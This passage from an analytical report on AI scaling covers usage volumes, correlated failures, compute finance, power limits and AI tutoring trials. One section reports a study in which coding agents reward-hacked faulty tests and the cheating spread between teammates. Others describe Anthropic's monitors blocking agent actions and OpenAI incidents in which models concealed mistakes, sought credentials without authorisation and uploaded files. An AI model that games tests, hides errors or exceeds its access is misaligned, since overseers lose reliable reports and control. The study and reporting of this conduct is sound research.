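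These uses are compatible. A company could treat a forecast loss as a reason to prepare new tests and stronger security before pretraining, and use capability and monitoring tests to decide whether its own staff may use the finished model. If developers want binding limits on both quantities, the effect depends on whether the rule stops a model for crossing either limit or only for crossing both. Under the two invented limits above, the first rule would stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, and the second would stop none of the four models.

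## Users, copies and the volume of use

Growth in deployment is growth in how much people and organisations use AI systems. A company can multiply the work a model does, and the mistakes it makes, without further training. A limit on loss or capability doesn't reflect this growth, because it stays the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Deployment can be measured in several ways.

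| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tried a system | Everyone who has used it at least once | Whether they came back |
| Active users | People who used it in a given week or month | How much each person used it |
| Requests | Messages or calls to a model | How much work each one starts |
| Tokens processed | Text that models read and write | What the text was for |
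| Agents running at once | Copies at work at the same moment | What each copy is allowed to do |
| Authority | Actions that agents may take without asking | How often they take them |

### How the counts diverge

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later, Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). A monthly count also includes people who use an app less than once a week, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably higher. News reports sometimes omit the period, as the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) does with Gemini's 1 billion users. Adding the two companies' figures would not give the number of people who use AI,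 because many people use both services.

The number of tokens processed has grown much faster than the number of users. In late 2025, Google had over 650 million monthly Gemini users and processed 7 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to its models. A year later, the number of users had grown about 1.5-fold and the number of these tokens about 4.6-fold, to nearly 32 billion a minute. That is 46 trillion a day, more than three times the amount of text used to train GPT-4. The user and token counts cover different customers, so dividing tokens by users would not give tokens per user.

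Use is also shifting towards stronger models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests per active business user grew 3.5-fold for the company's large reasoning models and 1.4-fold overall. The share of requests going to the large models therefore rose about 2.5-fold, a change that user counts alone would not show.

Agents still have few users by comparison. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had over 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). That is about 0.4% of OpenAI's September total. But one instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of requests and actions.

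Experienced users give these agents more authority than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface, so this pattern may not hold for other work.

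### Rate times volume

The simplest model of risk from use is

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

If OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users each sent ten messages a week, and one message in a million led to a serious failure, their 12 billion messages would produce 12,000 serious failures a week, or over 600,000 a year. The ten messages and the failure rate are assumptions, but at any fixed failure rate the number of failures grows in proportion to the number of messages. If volume grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Google's token traffic did, the failure rate would have to fall by 78% to keep the number of failures constant.

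Tests before release can easily miss failures this rare. With 10,000 test conversations and a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of seeing even one failure is 1%. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million would need about 3 million tests without a failure. In the example, OpenAI's users send that many messages in under three minutes.

Anthropic has published figures for its own agents. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked only about one decision in 47,000, but with more than a billion decisions that month, this came to over 21,000 blocked, or nearly 700 a day.

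The 21,000 figure counts the actions the monitor stopped. Some of these may have been harmless, and the monitor may have let through others that it should have stopped. A second monitor, which examines certain logs afterwards, flags one to two cases in every thousand, according to Infobae. That is at least 47 times the first monitor's rate, but the two rates may use different units, so the difference does not show how many bad decisions the first monitor missed.

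Failures also differ greatly in how much harm they do, which a single failure rate doesn't show. A wrong date in a school essay matters less than an agent deleting a company's records. Anthropic found in its economic research that use becomes more casual and personal in countries where adoption is mature. New users there may add many messages but fairly little risk, while a small number of agents with access to bank accounts could add a lot of risk. A better estimate would multiply the failure rate, volume and average harm separately for each kind of use, but outsiders have none of these numbers for most services.

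### Copies with the same flaws

Multiplying rate by volume gives the average number of failures. The spread around that average depends on whether the copies fail independently.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If failures are independent, the company can expect an average of one a day, and a day with more than five is very rare. Now suppose every failure comes from a shared flaw, and on one day in a thousand something triggers it in all the copies. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures happen a thousand at a time, almost three years apart on average.

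Most real cases lie in between. If n copies each fail with probability r, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

n × r × (1 − r) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as with independent failures.

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one copy will usually work on the rest. A bank that runs two copies of a model to check each other gets less protection than it would from two models with unrelated weaknesses. But the developer can repair all the copies with one update, which nobody can do for a thousand human employees. Whether that helps depends on how quickly the developer notices the fault, and a long record without failures is weak evidence against a flaw that nothing has triggered yet.

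### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team read each other's work, so a failure in one can make failures in others more likely. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

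Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. Agents in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

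Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of its agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of those working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated without it.

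In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No cheats in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

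Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model but cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Copies of a model therefore do not share every blind spot, since this one recognised as a reviewer what the model often did as a worker. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. The rejected code may have shown them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

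Warnings worked well if they came early. When the file had no labels and one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning, 12 did after a warning from one honest agent, and 2 did after warnings from two. But once the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then.

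Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents never cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing about 1.4 times per round. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for other agents.

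Copying cannot explain all of this. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the agents who were free to choose, so most of the first 11% must have had another reason to cheat. The failure of honest teammates may be one. In a follow-up, 14% of agents cheated when the file showed six honest teammates whose code had failed, and none cheated when it was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second one. The experiments that changed only a label are better evidence that agents influence each other, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in them.

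Cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Deployed teams may behave differently, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Even so, a failure rate measured on single agents would have predicted these teams' behaviour very poorly.

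### Forecasting adoption

Forecasters often assume that a new technology spreads along a logistic curve:

U(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

U is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the date when half the eventual users have joined. Growth is nearly exponential at first, because each user may introduce others, and slows as fewer potential users remain.

The early part of the curve contains little information about the ceiling. Gemini had about 650 million monthly users in October 2025 and 1 billion in October 2026. A curve with a ceiling of 1.5 billion can pass through both points, and so can one with a ceiling of 5 billion:

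| Assumed ceiling | October 2027 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.26 billion | 1.49 billion |
| 5 billion | 1.47 billion | 3.8 billion |

The forecasts differ by 17% after one year and by a factor of 2.6 after five. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported over 750 million, but this extra data point doesn't show which curve is right, because the curves give about 740 and 730 million for early 2026.

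Extending recent growth without a ceiling soon gives absurd results. Codex had 1.6 million users in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*) and passed 5 million three months later. If that pace continued, Codex would match OpenAI's entire September user base by August 2027.

Cohort data give a forecaster more to work with. A cohort is a group of people who started using a product in the same period, and the forecaster follows how many stay and how much they do. Total use is then the sum, over all cohorts, of

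people who joined × share still active × use per active person

Unless analysts separate users into cohorts by when they started, an influx of new users can hide a change in behaviour. In Claude Code, for example, new users give the agent full authority in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If each group accounts for half the sessions, the average is 30%. If rapid growth raises the new users' share to three quarters, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. When growth slows and the new users gain experience, the average rises again.

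Anthropic saw a similar pattern in how long Claude Code works before it stops. Most of the distribution changed little, which the company attributes to inexperienced newcomers. But the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Even cohort data can mislead, because experienced users may trust the agent more either because they have learned to or because people who distrusted it have left.

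Forecasts from past cohorts also assume that the product stays roughly the same, but AI products keep gaining new abilities. OpenAI compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on work from 19 business departments with how fast each department's use of frontier models grew. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in improvement account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in seven. Benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence about who will use a model next.

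The logistic curve is least suited to agents. The number of people limits the number of users, but one person can run a thousand agents. Computing capacity, cost and the supply of useful work limit the number of agents, and a forecast of users includes none of these.

### Rules based on reach

Legislators have used the number of users to decide which services need closer supervision. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a large reach once it has 10,000 registered business users, and Annex XIII also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion. A popular model can easily pass 10,000 businesses, but the Commission may still decide that it does not pose systemic risk.

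The EU's Digital Services Act sets a much higher threshold, an average of 45 million monthly users in the Union, or about a tenth of its population. Above that number, an online platform or search engine must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and undergo a yearly independent audit. These duties apply to the service, whatever model it uses and however little compute was used to train that model. But the act was written for platforms and search engines, so a chatbot's users count only if the chatbot fits one of these categories.

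Rules based on reach and rules based on compute cover different cases:

| Case | Rule based on reach | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small model in an app with 100 million users | Covered | Not covered |
| Very large model with a few specialist customers | Not covered | Covered |
| Very large model used only by its developer | Not covered | Can be covered |
| Efficient frontier model used only by its developer | Not covered | Not covered if below the threshold |
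| Small open-weight model that people run on their own computers | Nobody can count the users | Not covered |

Incident reporting can work without predicting which models will cause harm. The EU and California already require developers of the largest models to report the most serious incidents, but most failures are much less serious. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, in which models had, for example, concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation and uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI also set up a voluntary framework for further reports, since the industry had no common standard for disclosure. Six incidents could be alarming or reassuring depending on how much the models did in that time, so a regulator would need the volume of use to calculate a rate.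 It would also need a way to hear about scattered failures, because each of the 12,000 failures a week in the earlier example might look unimportant on its own.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case. A rule based on reach would count no users for Anthropic's 30,000 agents. California requires summaries of risk from internal use only from large developers above its compute threshold. Outsiders otherwise depend on what companies choose to show them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish defending the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help others go faster. Increasingly automated AI research takes place largely inside the companies, and CSET's expert workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls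 it "a potential source of major strategic surprise".

In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what leading developers know and what the public knows. Anthropic's measures of agent oversight do not require outside users. They include how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how quickly the monitors respond and how often they escalate a case. A regulator could ask for these figures from any company that runs more than a set number of agents. It would first have to define what counts as an agent, a decision and a blocked action, because a company with a stricter monitor would otherwise appear to have worse agents.

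## Money, electricity and the physical limits of growth

Every training run and every working agent needs chips, buildings and electricity, which someone has to pay for before they earn anything. Economists can therefore treat scaling as an investment process. Companies pay for data centres with current revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue. The data centres allow larger models and wider use, which may bring in the money for the next round of data centres. AI keeps scaling in this way only while companies can both finance and build the next round.

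### Spending, revenue and sites in late 2026

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report to investors. The total was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of it was for AI, since Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about two thirds of Amazon's share. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) instead counts spending by everyone who builds or equips data centres in the United States, and gets about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of the country's GDP.

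Revenue from AI is smaller and harder to measure. The economist Jared Bernstein put it at just under $300 billion in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter. At that rate, Nvidia's revenue would exceed $460 billion in a year, but most of it comes from other companies' capital budgets. Counting chip sales as AI revenue therefore counts investment in AI as a return on that investment.

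Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA published newer projections in its *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* summarise them. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, and Meta is building a larger one, Hyperion.

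| Quantity | Latest figure | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 | About $1 trillion in 2027 |
| Their free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital spending) | $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier | None |
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950–1,000 TWh in 2030 |
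| Data-centre capacity worldwide | 120 gigawatts (GW) | About 240 GW by 2030 |
| Largest AI data centre | Equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips | 3.7 million by January 2028 |

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, nine times as many as Grok 4 took to train. So for its owner, at least, something other than the size of the site keeps training runs below 10^27 operations.

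### Loops that speed growth up and slow it down

System dynamics is a method for studying how quantities affect each other in loops. In a reinforcing loop, an increase in one quantity works its way round and causes a further increase. In a balancing loop, it works its way round and causes a decrease. Here is one of each for AI:

- Reinforcing: more data centres → better models → higher expected revenue → more investment → more data centres
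- Balancing: more data centres → more demand for grid connections → longer waits for a connection → fewer new data centres

The balancing loop has one link in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of such links, and reinforcing if it has an even number or none.

*Limits to AI Growth* uses feedback loops to connect technical, economic, ecological and social perspectives. It lists six barriers to scaling: diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of training data, weak returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organised resistance. Its main diagram shows six reinforcing loops, including competition and hype, that drive growth, and one balancing loop, based on scaling laws, that limits it.

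The paper also argues that the industry's remedies tend to fail or move the damage elsewhere. Synthetic data eases the text shortage for a while but may pollute the text that later models learn from. New power plants ease the energy shortage but reduce the pressure to use less energy. More efficient chips and models make computing cheaper, so people use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect.

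Of these arguments, rebound fits the recent figures best. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. That would be enough electricity for at least 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, but some of it went into training, and much went into reasoning, video and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Use would also have grown without the savings, so the figures don't show how much of the growth the savings caused. The paper itself says the strength of the effect is still unknown.

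Throughout, the paper gives reasons for each link but no equations or estimates of its strength, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which loop will dominate or when. It asserts without proof that growth always ends "by design, or by disaster", but its first diagram allows a milder ending, in which growth slows as it nears a limit, as sales do when a market saturates. Growth leads to collapse only if it destroys the capacity that supports it. Experiments have shown this happening to models trained repeatedly on generated text, but the paper offers no comparable test for data centres and ecosystems.

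It described capital as "not yet scarce" and found that environmental and social harms did not feed back into growth. This was reasonable in 2025 but is now out of date, because by November 2026 both lenders and voters had begun to slow the building of data centres.

### Why early growth hides a ceiling

The logistic curve that forecasters use for adoption rests on a simple assumption, that the growth rate falls from its initial value r as the quantity x gets closer to a ceiling K:

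growth rate = r × (1 − x/K)

The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, even the lower ceiling has reduced the total by only 6.5%. Estimates of real growth, such as Epoch AI's for training compute, are far too uncertain to reveal so small a difference. The growth rate doesn't halve until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and by then at most one doubling is left.

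Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually slow AI growth into an S-curve, but write that nobody knows when those frictions will set in for automated AI research. Forecasters cannot determine the date from past growth, so they have to estimate the limits on growth from the supply of power, chips and money. New power plants and chip factories raise these limits, but usually years after they are ordered.

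### Power

The IEA projects that data centres will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular place in time, rather than a global shortage. This is already a constraint in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, where planned data centres would need far more power than the peak demand the grid can support. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A renewable power plant takes one to five years, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long.

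Some American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants on site. The IEA thinks such plants may supply 15–27 GW by 2030, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. To be reliable, a plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. Batteries and flexible contracts may help more. A data centre that agrees to draw less power at busy times puts less strain on the grid, and the IEA suggests connecting such sites sooner.

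Efficiency gains will allow more computing from the same amount of electricity. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 1.25-fold growth a year. *Limits to AI Growth* quotes an estimate that better chips and less precise arithmetic will make training eight times as energy-efficient between 2024 and 2030, or about 1.4-fold a year. Together these would allow computing to grow about 1.8-fold a year, whereas the world's stock of Nvidia computing power has recently grown 2.3-fold a year. Unless efficiency improves faster or the IEA's projection is too low, growth in compute will slow before 2030. The IEA says electricity use could grow faster after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

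### Chip production

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stores data close to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Both are in short supply. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that supply rather than demand was limiting its spending.

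So far the shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. New factories should eventually ease them, but building factories takes the same confidence in future demand as building data centres.

### Finance

Growth in the compute that companies can buy is growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. With spending up 84% and performance per dollar rising 49% a year, compute should grow about 2.7-fold a year (1.84 × 1.49). This is close to the measured 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. If the four companies kept increasing their spending by 84% a year, they would spend $8.4 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's American GDP, so spending growth must slow well before then.

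Published forecasts already imply a sharp slowdown in spending growth. According to Croucher, the European Central Bank cites forecasts that America's largest technology companies will spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and the same four companies, then after $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, about $3.8 trillion is left for the last three years. Spending would then grow by only about 12% a year, and the compute it buys by about 1.7-fold a year.

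The companies used to pay for most of this from profits. In September 2026 an analyst projected that the four would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Fitzgerald's figures for 2026 and 2027 alone come to over $1.7 trillion, so the gap could be larger. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company can fund its plan.

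Access to finance already limits weaker borrowers. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18% on 25 November. A company that borrows $100 for a server and repays it over six years must pay about $20 a year at 5% interest and $29 at 18%, so the same server has to earn 45% more to cover the payments. Stronger companies can still raise money. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public in November, but its shares fell below their initial price within a week.

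Whether the investment pays off depends mainly on how fast revenue grows. Bernstein estimated that the industry would need $2–3 trillion in revenue to justify the spending, which is 7 to 10 times what it has now. Reaching that would take about three years if revenue doubles every year, or five to six if it grows by half each year. The IEA reports that major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, but from a much smaller base than the whole industry's. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), Furman pointed out that customers can easily switch between companies' models. Competition could therefore keep prices low, so investors could lose money even if use grows quickly.

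Long commitments make an overshoot more likely. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, over four times its planned capital spending for 2026. If demand falls short of expectations, companies with such contracts may still have to take delivery. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports a European Central Bank warning that AI companies own parts of each other and depend on each other's orders. A fall in one company's spending would hurt several others at once.

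### Local opposition

Voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026 backed limits on data centres in many places. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the vote to a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 share index. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. This is the clearest case so far of a social harm from AI affecting its growth, though high interest rates and trouble at Nvidia also depressed shares that month.

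A 30% loss would mostly delay growth rather than end it. If new American computing capacity otherwise grew 1.7-fold a year, the delay would be about eight months. Developers can also build in other states or countries, and can split a training run among several smaller sites, each of which works on part of the data and periodically exchanges updates with the rest. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes almost three minutes. The sites must therefore exchange updates rarely, compress them or have much faster links. Splitting a run spreads its electricity demand over several grids but does not reduce it.

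### What the building boom adds to American output

Furman estimates that the data-centre boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra spending. That spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that 75% of it goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP. In the model, the central bank also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing.

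Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to 0.6%. Furman leaves out productivity gains from AI, which he considers small so far and debatable. If both booms reversed, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. But the model assumes that busts have equal and opposite effects to booms, and Bernstein fears that hidden debts could make a bust worse.

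The economist Ernie Tedeschi found that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*. Tedeschi's figures cover one quarter's growth, whereas Furman measures how much larger the economy has become, so their results need not match. By either measure, investment spending is a very poor guide to what AI adds to national output.

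### Emissions, water and electricity bills

Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projects a 70% rise in carbon emissions from data centres by 2030. Their electricity use would double over the same period, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%. The energy mix varies greatly by region. By 2030, gas may supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal about 50% for AI data centres in China, and renewables around 70% for data centres in Europe. In an earlier report, the IEA expected data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of emissions from electricity worldwide. That would add substantially to climate change, but policy for the other 98% of electricity emissions matters far more.

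Water is more of a local problem, because a river or aquifer serves a limited area. *Limits to AI Growth* reports that Google's data centres used 16 billion litres in 2021 and 28 billion in 2023. The paper also describes residents of Oregon paying higher electricity bills because of data centres, while the IEA finds no clear relationship so far between growth in data centres and electricity prices. Both may be right, because a data centre can lower everyone's bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share, but can raise them if it needs costly new lines and the utility spreads the cost over all its customers.

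### Forecasts that someone can build and pay for

A forecast of compute should include the yearly budget, number of chips and gigawatts of power it would require. In the rough calculations above, the electricity projections allow compute to grow 1.8-fold a year, and the spending forecasts allow 1.7-fold. These estimates are not fully independent, since the IEA's outlook already takes finance into account. But both are far below the growth in frontier training compute, which has been fivefold a year since 2020. At 1.75-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take about 12 years instead of 4.3, unless training takes a growing share of all chips. Capabilities could still improve faster than compute grows, through better methods or through AI that speeds up AI research.

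Governments also have ways to influence physical growth that they lack with software. A large site is visible long before it opens, and the IEA already tracks 93 AI data centres by satellite. A local authority can attach conditions to a permit, and a grid operator can decide who connects first and who pays for new lines. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use so that utilities can plan. Financial regulators could require companies to publish their purchase commitments and their stakes in each other, which would help investors and forecasters.

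These powers affect how fast the industry grows and who bears the costs, but they are a poor way to control particular models. A permit office can't easily tell whether a building trains models or serves them, and strict rules in one region may lead developers to build the next site in another. About 32,000 chips can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is about 2% of Colossus 2, so a developer could train such a model in a data centre too small to attract much attention.

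## Effects on work, institutions and different groups of people

An effect of AI is a change in an outcome, such as exam results, wages or output per hour, compared with what would have happened without AI. Capability is what a system can do in a test, and use is how much people do with it. A company can buy a very capable model for all its staff and see no effect, because few of them use it or because they spend the time it saves checking its answers.

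*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones. Results in ordinary classrooms have varied far more.

### Three trials of AI tutors

In three trials reported in 2026, researchers randomly chose which classrooms, year groups or instructors would get an AI tutor. They measured the difference in results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

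Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the mathematics classrooms built two lessons a week around Gemini. In these lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini and then led a discussion. An outside organisation ran the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini.

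*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen year groups, students who had fallen behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy in their daily remedial sessions. They could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click, and it gave hints instead of answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, sometimes with other software.

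*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to receive an AI assistant for their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructors selected. Students did not have to use it.

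| Trial | Use of the tutor | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 69% of students used it for at least the requested 12 hours | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Tennessee | 96% tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics, for the whole programme |
| Maryland | 15% used it at least once | −0.37 SD in final grades between sections of the same course; −0.29 SD in all courses, not significant at the 5% level |

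In Tennessee, the gains were about the same as Khan Academy produces without an AI tutor, so its tutor, Khanmigo, may have added little. Students wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The Maryland result is harder to explain. If a tutor affects only the students who use it, then

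effect of offering the tutor = share of students who use it × effect on those students

Google estimates that 12 hours with Gemini raised a student's result by 0.38 SD, and multiplying this by 0.69 gives the 0.26 in the table. For Maryland, the same formula implies that each user lost about 2.5 SD. Playtech's Romanian news report *AI la facultate* gives an average loss of 4.12 points out of 100, so each user would have lost about 28 points. Such a loss is very hard to believe, because about 40% of users opened the assistant for only one session.

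If the loss was real, most of it must have had other causes. Instructors with an official assistant may have taught differently, or their students may have felt freer to use ChatGPT. Chance may also have contributed, because with only 30 instructors a few strict markers can shift the average. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that many of the study's main claims are unsupported or wrong. The trial provides good evidence that students may ignore a tutor they are offered, though its evidence that AI tutors harm learning is weak.

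A larger trial found the opposite effect. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, such as role-play exercises and coaches that ask questions before giving answers. The trial covered 7,200 students, whose results in exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes, but they had too little data to tell which designs worked. Maryland's instructors could also adapt their assistant by switching it from direct answers to a tutoring mode, but only two had that mode on at the end of term.

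*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average effect in 14 other experiments at 0.19 standard deviations. AI usually seems to help students learn, but that average is a poor predictor of the effect in a school that gives students access to AI without further support.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general theory on the distance between capability and effect in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Their argument has four premises:

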